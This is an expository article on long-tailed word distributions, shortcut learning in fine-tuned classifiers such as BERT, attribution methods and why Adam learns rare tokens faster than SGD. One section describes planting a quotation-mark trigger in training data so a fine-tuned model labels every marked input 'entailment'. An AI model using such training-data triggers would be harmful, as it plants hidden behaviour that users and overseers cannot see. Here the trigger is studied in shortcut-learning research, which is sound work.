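# Long-tailed word distributions and early shortcut learning in language models

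## Word frequencies, shortcuts and how language models are trained

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large collection of it. In any such collection, a small share of the words, such as "the" and "of", make up most of the text, and most words are rare. Statisticians call this a long-tailed distribution, in which the few most frequent words form the head and the many rare ones form the tail. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, argued that this distribution explains why language models rely on shortcuts, meaning cues that give the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. On their account, a model uses the words at the head, learns the tail poorly, and picks up the shortcuts in the first iterations of training.

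If models learn shortcuts first, someone who wants a model without a given shortcut has to decide when to act. They could change the data before training, intervene during the first iterations, or correct the model after training. The best choice depends on what "first" means and which tail is meant.

### Words, tokens and Zipf's law

Words can be counted as running words or as distinct types. The phrase "to be or not to be" has six running words but only four types, because "to" and "be" each occur twice. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most frequent type has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf’s law revisited*, credit Estoup with reporting this pattern and Zipf with popularising it. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Starting from the count for "the", a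 strict 1/k rule would give 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and". The fit is decent but not exact, and Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, found that word frequencies have a good deal of reliable structure beyond the simple law.

The law makes it possible to work out how much of a text the head covers. Take a vocabulary of 80,000 types that follows it exactly. The type at rank k then has a share of (1/k) / H(80,000) of the running words, where H(n) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The top 5 percent of types are the first 4,000, and their shares add up to

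H(4,000) / H(80,000) = 8.87 / 11.87 ≈ 0.75.

The 4,000 most common types, one twentieth of the 80,000 in the vocabulary, cover about three quarters of the text. The 100 most common types alone cover about 44 percent, while the rarer half of the vocabulary covers about 6 percent. In a text of a million running words, the type at rank 4,000 would occur about 21 times and the rarest type about once.

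Real text departs from Zipf's law among rare words. In the Gutenberg corpus of books, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the frequencies of very rare words fall off with an exponent above two, compared with one in Zipf's law. Common words would then make up even more of the text. But Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stress in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that rare items together make up a large part of the data, so slow progress on them holds back a model's average performance.

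Language models read and predict tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Tokens are commonly made by byte-pair encoding. As *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) describes it, the procedure finds the most frequent pair of adjacent units in a corpus, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. A common word usually ends up as a single token and a rare word as several pieces. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes that the resulting vocabulary is very unlikely to match existing words or their meaningful parts. A rare word can consist of fairly common pieces, so a ranking of tokens by frequency differs somewhat from a ranking of words. Token frequencies are still uneven, and Kunstner and colleagues treat them as following the same kind of law as word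 frequencies, in vocabularies that can exceed 100,000 entries.

### Loss, steps and checkpoints

Most current language models are trained to predict the next token. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 at every position. Researchers usually report the average loss over all positions. Because this average counts every occurrence of a token, rather than counting each distinct token (or type) once, a model can lower it a lot while still predicting most types badly.

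Training lowers the loss in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program computes how the loss would change if each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, or parameters) changed slightly. A rule called the optimizer then uses the result to adjust the weights. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, which lets researchers examine later what the model had learned by then.

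Language models are usually trained in two phases. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of general text. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, for example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics, books, papers and code. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across checkpoints and defined a token's learning time as the step at which its loss makes its main drop. The second phase, fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If the task is to sort sentence pairs into three classes, the model assigns probabilities to three labels instead of a whole vocabulary, so giving each label equal probability gives a loss of only 1.10.

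Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from fine-tuning BERT, whose base version has 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards. BERT is pretrained to fill in masked words within a passage rather than to predict the next word, but it also learns by assigning probabilities to tokens. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs in batches of 32. With a training set of 393,000 pairs, each epoch takes about 12,000 steps. "Early" can therefore mean the start of pretraining, the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or a checkpoint saved after the first epoch, when the model has seen every training example once.

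### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when the data differ. The standard example comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

To build the large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write the hypotheses. Under the instructions reproduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), workers had to write one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. An easy way to write a definitely incorrect sentence is to add a negation. For a premise about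 a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this pair as an example and calls such by-products of the writing process annotation artifacts.

Enough workers did this for the word "not" to become a usable clue. A model can then answer "contradiction" whenever sentence B contains it, without comparing B to A. In one pair from the data of Williams and colleagues, sentence A mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and sentence B claims that the money was still not enough to solve the problem. The correct label is "neutral", but the shortcut gives "contradiction". Training examples like this, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, are called minority examples.

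Gururangan and colleagues measured how well such clues predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not do the task as intended, but it still reached 67 percent accuracy on SNLI, an inference dataset built on image captions, where always choosing the most common label gives 34 percent. On the later and more varied MNLI, it reached about 53 percent against a baseline of 35. No single word accounts for these results. Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI occurs in at most 7.6 percent of the contradiction examples, which suggests that workers used many different tricks. The individual examples are not faulty. The sentence about the woman with the bamboo sticks does contradict its premise, and the problem is how often negation and contradiction occur together across the dataset.

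This kind of experiment shows that the clues exist, but not whether a model that reads both sentences uses them. Finding that out requires test data in which the clues no longer work. Researchers therefore report accuracy on such data, called out-of-distribution accuracy, alongside in-distribution accuracy, which is measured on test data like the training data.

### The datasets

The studies in later sections mostly use the same few datasets.

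- MNLI, the corpus of Williams and colleagues, has 392,702 training pairs and covers ten genres of written and spoken English. The three labels are about equally common, because each worker wrote one hypothesis for each.
- The MNLI hard subset consists of the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. The best of the three inference models that they tested fell from 77.0 percent on the full matched test set to 64.1 percent on the hard part.
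- HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated from templates, has 30,000 pairs and targets a different shortcut, the assumption that A implies B whenever all the words of B occur in A. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", though the words overlap completely.
- FEVER asks whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. *CFEVER* (2024), a paper on a Chinese counterpart, puts its size at 185,445 claims, which annotators made by revising Wikipedia sentences.
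- The FEVER symmetric test sets pair each claim with evidence that supports it and evidence that refutes it, so that no phrase in the claim favours either label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, introduced the design with 956 pairs, and the 2021 paper by Du and colleagues uses two versions of 712 pairs each.

A model can score 50 percent on HANS either by guessing or by always following the overlap shortcut. Half of the pairs are entailments, and a model that always follows the shortcut gets all of those right and all the others wrong. McCoy and colleagues found nearly this pattern in all four models they tested, including BERT. HANS does not directly test the "not" shortcut, so an improvement on HANS is a different result from an improvement on the MNLI hard subset.

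In FEVER, the clues are in the claims. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on claims without any evidence and got 61.7 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3. With the evidence included and only the "supports" and "refutes" cases counted, BERT scored 86.2 percent on the ordinary development set and 58.3 percent on the pairs written for the symmetric set. The new pairs use only words found in the original dataset, so unfamiliar words cannot explain the drop. This matters for any explanation based on rare words in the tail.

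### Three long tails

Writers on this subject use "long tail" for three different distributions, and they differ in what is ranked and by what.

- Words ranked by raw frequency. This is the distribution in Zipf's law, with "the" at its head and a word like "lacto-vegetarian" far down its tail.
- Words ranked by association with a label. A usual score is local mutual information (LMI), which grows with how often a word and a label occur together and with how strongly the word predicts the label. Among two-word phrases in FEVER, Schuster and colleagues found "did not" at the top for the "refutes" label, and 83 percent of its occurrences in the training claims carry that label. A word that is equally common under every label scores zero, however frequent it is.
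- Training examples ranked by how common their pattern is. In the MNLI training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments with one of the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

The word "no" ranks among the more frequent words in English, but entailment pairs that contain it rank among the rarest patterns in MNLI, where the word is strongly associated with "contradiction". A model may have been trained on millions of instances of "no" in pretraining and still misclassify such a pair.

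Evidence about one of these tails may not apply to another. In pretraining, the model has to predict rare tokens and has few chances to learn each one. In fine-tuning on MNLI, it predicts one of three labels, all about equally common, and the words are only input. Even if pretrained models learn frequent tokens before rare ones, it would take a separate experiment to show that a fine-tuned model learns the link between "not" and "contradiction" before it learns to compare two sentences. Similarly, the 75 percent coverage figure worked out above holds only when words are ranked by raw frequency. Du and colleagues also put the boundary of the head at the top 5 percent in their 2021 paper, but they rank words by LMI, so the figure does not apply to their head.

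## The claim that models rely on the head of the word distribution

Du and colleagues based the claim on a comparison of two word rankings. The first ranks the words in the training data by how strongly they are associated with a label. The second ranks the words in a single example by how much each contributed to a trained model's prediction. They reasoned that the model is relying on shortcuts if the words that contribute most to its prediction also rank near the top of the first ranking. They made this comparison for BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and FEVER.

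### Ranking words by label

The first ranking uses local mutual information. For a word w and a label y,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) ).

Here p(w, y) is the share of all word occurrences in the training set that are w in an example with label y. The fraction inside the logarithm compares the share of w's occurrences that have label y with the share of all word occurrences that do. Words that are less common in examples with label y than in other examples get a negative score.

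Du and colleagues adopted their formula from Schuster and colleagues, who preferred it to the simpler p(y|w) because p(y|w) favours rare words. A word that occurs only once has a p(y|w) of 1 for the label of its one example, which tells us very little. Multiplying by p(w, y) solves this problem, but it also makes frequency part of the score.

The calculation in this table uses invented counts to show how much frequency matters. It assumes three equally common labels, so p(y) is 1/3, and gives the scores for "contradiction". The scores are not divided by the total number of words, which keeps them readable and does not change the ranking, because the total is the same for every word.

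| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 × ln 1.50 ≈ 8,100 |
| the | 500,000 | 34% | 170,000 × ln 1.02 ≈ 3,400 |
| nobody | 1,000 | 95% | 950 × ln 2.85 ≈ 1,000 |

"Nobody" almost determines the label and "the" barely helps predict it, yet "the" scores more than three times as high. If the share of "the" in contradictions were 33 percent instead of 34, its score would be about −1,700 and it would fall from near the top of the list to near the bottom. A tiny imbalance between the labels therefore determines whether a very common word belongs to the head.

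The same thing happens in real data. In Schuster and colleagues' list for the "refutes" label in FEVER, "to be" ranks above "unable to", although only 50 percent of the occurrences of "to be" carry that label, compared with 88 percent for "unable to". A different score would put different words at the top. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a log-frequency variant of LMI and reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurs only with "contradiction" in its data. Replacing the count with its logarithm in the invented example moves "nobody" to the top with a score of 7.2, followed by "not" with 4.0 and "the" with 0.2.

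Du and colleagues ranked every word by its LMI with each label. They defined the head as the top 5 percent because they found that this captured most of the shortcut words, so they must have had some idea of which words were shortcuts before they ran the test. They describe the head as mostly stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), negations, punctuation and numbers, which they say carry little information for the task.

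### Scoring words by their contribution

The second ranking needs an attribution, a score for how much each input word contributed to a prediction. The gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, is an obvious candidate, but it is misleading where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

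Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

F is the model's output, xᵢ is the i-th input number, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

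Du and colleagues applied the method to the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Their model represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers, and the baseline sets them all to zero. They approximated the integral in 50 steps and used the length (L2 norm) of each word's resulting vector as its score. A length is never negative, so a word that lowers the probability of the correct label can score as high as one that raises it. The word scores also no longer add up to the change in the output.

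Finally, they checked how often the highest-scored words of a training example belong to the LMI head.

| Share of training examples in which the head contains | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| the top-scored word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| at least one of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| at least one of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues read these figures as evidence that models overly exploit words with high LMI.

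### Comparing the results with chance

Whether 25.3 percent is a lot depends on how often a random word would fall in the head. Du and colleagues do not give that figure in the main text or the appendix.

To judge whether 25.3 percent is high, we need the share of running words that belong to the head, which is the chance that a word picked at random from the same text is a head word. The head's share of distinct words, 5 percent, is the wrong baseline because it assumes words are picked at random from the vocabulary. Models are given sentences, and common words make up most of any sentence.

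If the head were the top 5 percent of words by raw frequency, Zipf's law would have it cover about 75 percent of the running words. The LMI head for one label must cover less, because it leaves out every common word that is slightly rarer under that label, but how much less is hard to say without counting. If each pick is independent, chance alone would put at least one head word among three in 66 percent of cases when the head covers about 30 percent of the running words. Chance would produce the FEVER result of 31.4 percent if the head covered about 12 percent. Neither share seems implausible for a list full of stop words and punctuation. If the true coverage is higher, the models chose head words less often than chance would.

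The MNLI figures give another hint that the preference may be weak. The top word was in the head 25.3 percent of the time. When it was not, the second word was in the head about 35 percent of the time (26.0 of the remaining 74.7 points). If models gave the most weight to head words, one would expect the top word to be the most likely to come from the head.

FEVER's top-scored words fall in the head less than half as often as MNLI's. This is also odd, because FEVER's labels appear at least as easy to predict from one sentence. When Du and colleagues trained a model on FEVER claims without the evidence, it reached 67.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.1 percent for the model that saw both. The simple hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues reached about 53 percent on MNLI. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and tasks differ.

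The top-scored word lay outside the head in about three quarters of the MNLI examples and nine tenths of the FEVER examples, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models concentrate mainly on the head. The test also does not measure how well a model has learned. Showing that models learn the tail poorly would require comparing their accuracy on examples that depend on tail words with their accuracy on other examples.

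### What a high attribution means

Du and colleagues also found that the top-scored word was usually in the hypothesis in MNLI and in the claim in FEVER, which is harder to attribute to chance. In MNLI, the hypothesis contained it in 75.8 percent of the entailment examples, 94.6 percent of the contradictions and 96.3 percent of the neutral examples. In FEVER, the claim contained it in 83.8 percent of the examples with too little information, 99.4 percent of the supported ones and 99.9 percent of the refuted ones. Annotators wrote both the hypotheses and the claims. These are usually the shorter sentences in the examples the paper prints, so a randomly picked word would come from them less than half of the time. Position does not explain the result either, because the hypothesis comes second in the MNLI inputs and the claim comes first in the FEVER inputs.

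This fits what other researchers found about annotation artifacts, but it does not show that the models ignored the other sentence. On top of BERT, Du and colleagues put a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in both directions, followed by layers that choose the label. They computed the attributions only for this upper part. Its inputs are BERT's output vectors, and BERT has already mixed information from both sentences into every vector. A high score at the position of "not" therefore shows that the upper part used the vector at that position, but that vector could carry the result of comparing the two sentences. The FEVER accuracies suggest that the evidence did matter, since adding it to the claims raised accuracy by 17.9 points.

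Du and colleagues suggest that the LSTM on top of the models made shortcut learning worse. Their unmodified model reached only 52.2 percent on HANS, while earlier studies with a simpler classifier on top of BERT-base had reported better results.

Even if the attributions did isolate each word's contribution, a word in the head can still be the right one to use. In one of the paper's examples, the premise says a factual record provided an important context for a legal question, and the hypothesis says the record gave no context. The paper presents the model's answer, "contradiction", as shortcut learning, but a person who understood both sentences would also point to "no". In another example, the premise mentions raising national saving to 19 and the hypothesis says that savings are 18 now. The model wrongly predicts entailment, which Du and colleagues attribute to the "shortcut number 18".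 But a careful reader would also compare 18 with 19, so the high score for "18" could come from a failed comparison.

Integrated gradients has problems of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that attributions are hard to evaluate by experiment, because an odd result may come from the model or from the method. They therefore argued from axioms, and claimed that these single out one method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that counterexamples to this claim have since appeared, and they offer repaired versions. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommended a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero. In a classifier with three labels, no baseline can satisfy this for every label at once, because the three probabilities add up to 1.

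More recent work compares attributions with what happens when someone actually changes the model or its input:

- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested integrated gradients and several alternatives on internal features of a language model. The methods agreed fairly well with each other (correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of switching features off or strengthening them. Getting the same ranking from two methods is thus weak evidence that the ranking is right.
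- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients describe tiny changes and do not match the effect of realistic ones. Methods that delete or replace inputs have a different weakness, because they can put the model in situations that it never met in training.
- *DMDIntel* (2026) found that on a hate speech dataset, integrated gradients often picked out a few toxic keywords and overlooked other words that mattered in context. If it does the same on MNLI, part of the apparent preference for keywords comes from the method.
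- *ICE* (2026) found that how faithful an attribution appears depends on the intervention used to check it, and that this holds across languages.

None of these studies repeated the 2021 analysis, and the first scored internal features instead of words, so they do not show that the 2021 rankings were wrong. However, they make it risky to infer what a model uses from integrated gradients alone.

### The planted quotation mark

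Du and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not rely on attributions. They added a straight double quotation mark, which is rare in the original data, to the start of the hypothesis in a random 10 percent of the entailment examples in the MNLI training set. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and tested it on the MNLI hard subset with the mark added to every hypothesis.

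The model labelled every test example "entailment". On the ordinary validation set, without the mark, it scored 81.96 percent, close to the 82.37 percent of a DistilBERT trained on unaltered data. For the example about national saving, the model answered "contradiction" with a probability of 0.53 without the mark, but adding the mark changed its answer to "entailment" with a probability that rounds to 1.00.

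This is much stronger evidence than the attributions, because only the mark changed in the input. It also shows that such a shortcut needs little data. About a third of the MNLI training examples are entailments, so the mark was in roughly 13,000 hypotheses, or 3.3 percent of the training set.

Du and colleagues take the result as confirmation that models rely on features with high LMI. The mark's LMI was very high and, according to the appendix, much higher than that of any other shortcut feature. The mark occurred 13,000 times, nearly always in entailments, which gives a score of 13,000 × ln 3 ≈ 14,000 on the scale of the invented table.

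Frequency alone cannot explain the result. Words like "the" are far more common in the training data than the planted mark, and they do not force one answer. Unlike those words, the mark predicted the label almost perfectly. But planting it raised both its frequency and its predictive value, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Du and colleagues did not run either of two tests that could separate these effects: planting the mark equally often under all three labels, which would keep its frequency and remove its predictive value, or varying the number of planted examples while keeping the association perfect.

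The mark also differs from natural shortcuts such as "not". The training data contain many examples in which "not" appears and the label is something other than "contradiction", but there were hardly any such minority examples for the mark, so the model had almost no chance to learn that the mark could be wrong. We should not expect "not" to override everything else in the same way.

### Editing natural shortcuts out of sentences

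Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran a similar test on shortcuts already in MNLI. They point out that "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but that we cannot tell from this alone whether a model trained on the dataset uses the word.

Ravuru and Srivastava first have a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a sentence pair has the pattern. They keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a label and confirm the association on a separate part of the data. Next, they look at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should give the associated label too often in these cases. In the main test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove each pattern that passed this check while keeping the relation between the two sentences,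 and a second language model checks that the relation is unchanged. If the probability of the associated label then drops significantly, they count the pattern as one the classifier uses.

Nine of the 10 patterns passed for BERT, including patterns of negation and word overlap. Only 6 passed for RoBERTa, which has a similar design but was pretrained differently. RoBERTa did not respond to the patterns associated with "contradiction" that BERT relied on. On sentiment classification, the procedure found no pattern that the models used.

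So BERT does use negation as a shortcut, as Du and colleagues believed. But both models learned from the same MNLI data, so each word had the same LMI score for both. A ranking of words in the dataset therefore cannot explain why one model uses a pattern and the other does not. The individual results should be treated with some caution, because one rewrite often removed several patterns at once and the effect of one pattern may have been attributed to another.

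### How the claim changed in later papers

Du and colleagues write in their abstract that the models have a "strong preference for features located at the head of the long-tailed distribution". In the body of the paper, they define this distribution by local mutual information (LMI), and one heading refers to a preference for "features of high local mutual information". Later summaries left out that the distribution is defined by LMI.

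Du, He and colleagues (2022) restated the finding in their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. They write that the tokens in the training set follow a long-tailed distribution and that "LLM models" concentrate mainly on its head. They do not mention LMI in this passage, so a reader would probably assume that the tokens are ranked by raw frequency. "LLM" is also easy to misread today, because the survey focuses on models with fewer than a billion parameters and the finding it cites comes from BERT-based classifiers. A later section uses the long tail in another sense, with easy training examples as the head and hard ones as the tail.

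Bihani and Rayz (2024) went further in *Learning Shortcuts*, writing that LLMs "tend to focus on the head of the word distribution" and that early shortcuts impede later learning. Du and colleagues had argued from a separate experiment on the order of training examples that models pick up shortcuts early, but they also wrote that models then gradually learn features in the tail.

Later work reused the test as well as the wording. In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz applied it to five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. They called a prediction "shortcut-cued" if the three words with the highest attributions overlapped with the LMI head of the predicted label. Between 51 and 97 percent of predictions met this criterion, which they described as more than chance because it was above 50 percent, but there is no reason for chance to be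 50 percent here. If one match among three words is enough, random picks would reach 50 percent once the head covered about 21 percent of the running words, and Bihani and Rayz did not measure its coverage.

Their examples show another weakness of the test. It counts both the exclamation mark and the word "awesome" in "This is awesome!" as shortcuts to a positive label, even though they acknowledge that "awesome" is the more dependable clue. On a sentiment task, words with a high LMI will often be the ones that express the sentiment.

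They also ran the test on models before fine-tuning. For some models, the share of shortcut-cued predictions fell after fine-tuning, especially on a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. A model that has never seen a dataset's labels cannot have learned shortcuts to them. The share before fine-tuning would therefore indicate how often the test gives a positive result for other reasons, which is close to the missing chance baseline.

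### Lexical shortcuts in current models

People now mostly use large language models by describing a task in a prompt, often with a few solved examples, and without fine-tuning. Shortcuts can then come from pretraining or from the prompt. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on these shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. If a word appears with one label in the solved examples, models tend to give that label to new inputs containing the word. Larger models do this too, and some of the studies found them more susceptible, possibly because they are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt.

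The survey contradicts the 2021 account on one point. Du and colleagues described the head as mostly function words, punctuation and numbers, but later studies found that prompted models rely more on content words and phrases than on stop words. Negations matter in both settings. Song and colleagues also cite an analysis in which common words with a misleading link to a label contributed most to predictions of that label. This finding is closer to the original claim because it combines frequency and association, but it also rests on an attribution method.

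Newer models can also make the opposite mistake from BERT on MNLI, which gives too much weight to "not" and "never". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", giving too little weight to "cannot". The negation weakens the models' preference for the wrong answer, but certain attention components strengthen it again. When the researchers switched off some of these components, the models largely behaved as expected. They traced the bias to pretraining rather than to labels in a fine-tuning set.

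Other shortcuts do not depend on particular words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on links between a prompt's grammatical form and its subject area. A ranking of single words would not reveal these shortcuts. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because it is unknown whether their training data included the collection containing these links. The study did not cover reasoning models.

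Raw frequency is a more natural explanation for one effect. The 2022 survey by Du and colleagues describes a study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 favoured answers common in their pretraining text. This effect concerns the tokens a model produces and arises in pretraining.

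## Why frequent tokens are learned before rare ones

During pretraining, each occurrence of a token contributes to updates to the model's weights, so common tokens contribute more than rare ones. How much this affects the order of learning depends on the optimizer. With the simplest optimizer, the time needed to learn a token grows in proportion to its rarity. Commonly used optimizers weaken this relationship but do not always remove it. In this section, the head and tail are the most and least common tokens, ranked by raw frequency.

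### Gradient descent

The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the gradient:

w ← w − a · gradient.

The constant a is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

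Kunstner and colleagues use a deliberately oversimplified model to show how frequency enters. Each class k (in a language model, each token that could come next) has a weight wₖ of its own, with a best value of 0 and a loss of ½wₖ². The training loss is the average over the data, so it counts each class in proportion to its frequency pₖ. The gradient for wₖ is then pₖ·wₖ, and each step multiplies wₖ by 1 − a·pₖ. After t steps,

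wₖ(t) = (1 − a·pₖ)ᵗ · wₖ(0).

The error on class k, meaning the distance of wₖ from 0, shrinks by the same factor. Under Zipf's law, pₖ = p₁/k. With a step size of a = 1/p₁, the error on the most common class falls to zero in one step, while the error on the class at rank k is multiplied by 1 − 1/k at each step.

| Rank by frequency | Error left after one step | Steps until the error halves |
|---|---|---|
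| 100 | 99% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 693 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 6,931 |

Rare classes are learned later only because of the weighting by frequency. They are no harder than the common ones. All classes have the same loss function, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 would solve any of them in one step if it were the only class.

A larger step size does not help much, because all classes share it. If a exceeds 2/p₁, the factor for the most common class falls below −1 and its error grows. At a = 3/p₁, the error doubles and changes sign at each step. So the step size can at most double, which would halve the times in the table. The class at rank 10,000 would need a step size 10,000 times larger to finish in one step.

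Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for the cross-entropy loss, which language models use. They studied a simple classifier in which all examples of a class have the same input and different classes have unrelated inputs. With very small steps, the loss on class k eventually falls in proportion to 1/(pₖ·t), so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss.

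### Sign descent and Adam

Sign descent keeps the direction of each weight's gradient and ignores its size:

w ← w − a · sign(gradient).

In the toy model, frequency changes the size of the gradient but never its sign, so an update that uses only the sign doesn't depend on pₖ. If all weights start at 1 and the step size a is 0.01, every class's weight reaches its best value after 100 steps, whatever the class's rank. However, the steps never get smaller on their own, so the weights end up jumping back and forth around their best values unless a is lowered during training.

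Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2015, has become the standard optimizer for language models. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g².

Adam changes each weight by −a·m/√v, where a is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient, apart from small corrections for the first steps and for values of v near zero. If one token's gradient is always 1,000 times smaller than another's, its m and √v are both 1,000 times smaller, so the step is the same size.

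This cancellation is exact only for steady gradients. When training uses batches, a rare token produces a small gradient at most steps and a much larger one when it appears in the batch. Some dependence on frequency can therefore remain, and it can even affect which solution training reaches.

Dividing by the size of the gradient also needs a justification, since a small gradient could mean that a weight is already close to its best value. The right step size depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. In the toy model, the curvature for class k is pₖ and the ideal step size is 1/pₖ. Kunstner and colleagues found something similar in a linear classifier: as training progressed, the gradient and the curvature for a class's weights both came to follow the class's frequency. Dividing by the gradient then roughly corrects for the curvature. This relation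 is not a general property of the loss, since it was absent at the start of training and they also found weights for which it was reversed.

### Experiments on text and images

To test whether real models behave this way, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used a vocabulary of 50,608 tokens and batches of about 524,000 tokens, and tuned a constant step size for each optimizer. For the analysis, they grouped the tokens by frequency so that each group covered about 10 percent of the data.

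These groups contain very different numbers of tokens. If the frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the first group would contain only the one or two most common tokens, while the last would contain about 34,000, or two thirds of the vocabulary.

The model made little or no progress on the rare groups with SGD, but made progress on all of them with Adam. The same pattern appeared on validation text. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the average loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training.

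Learning token frequencies explains at least part of why the loss on rare tokens rises above its starting value. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 on each. If the model then learns only how common each token is, it lowers the probability of rare tokens, and under Zipf's law its average loss on the rarest group would be about 12.7. The model has to learn to use the context before its loss on that group falls below the starting value.

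Text differs from images in many ways besides word frequencies, so Kunstner and colleagues also created a frequency imbalance in image data. They started with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 10 classes of about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each. They made the new images by copying existing ones and putting a small barcode in the corner, and labeled each by both its digit and its barcode. The new classes make up about half of the data.

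On the original digits, gradient descent and Adam both brought the loss of a small image network close to zero. On the combined dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. When the researchers trained the network on only the barcoded images, whose classes are equally common, both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes themselves were not the difficulty.

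Gradient descent was slow in this experiment because rare classes contributed too little to the average gradient, even though every step used the whole dataset. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped. Weighting each class by 1/√pₖ, where pₖ is its frequency, consistently improved on plain SGD across the four problems tested, but weighting by 1/pₖ made results worse on two of them.

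However, class imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues constructed datasets in which common and rare classes improve equally fast. They made the inputs of all examples nearly orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions), so a weight change that helps with one example has almost no effect on any other. The model then has to learn each example separately, so having 5,000 examples of a class does not help it learn that class faster.

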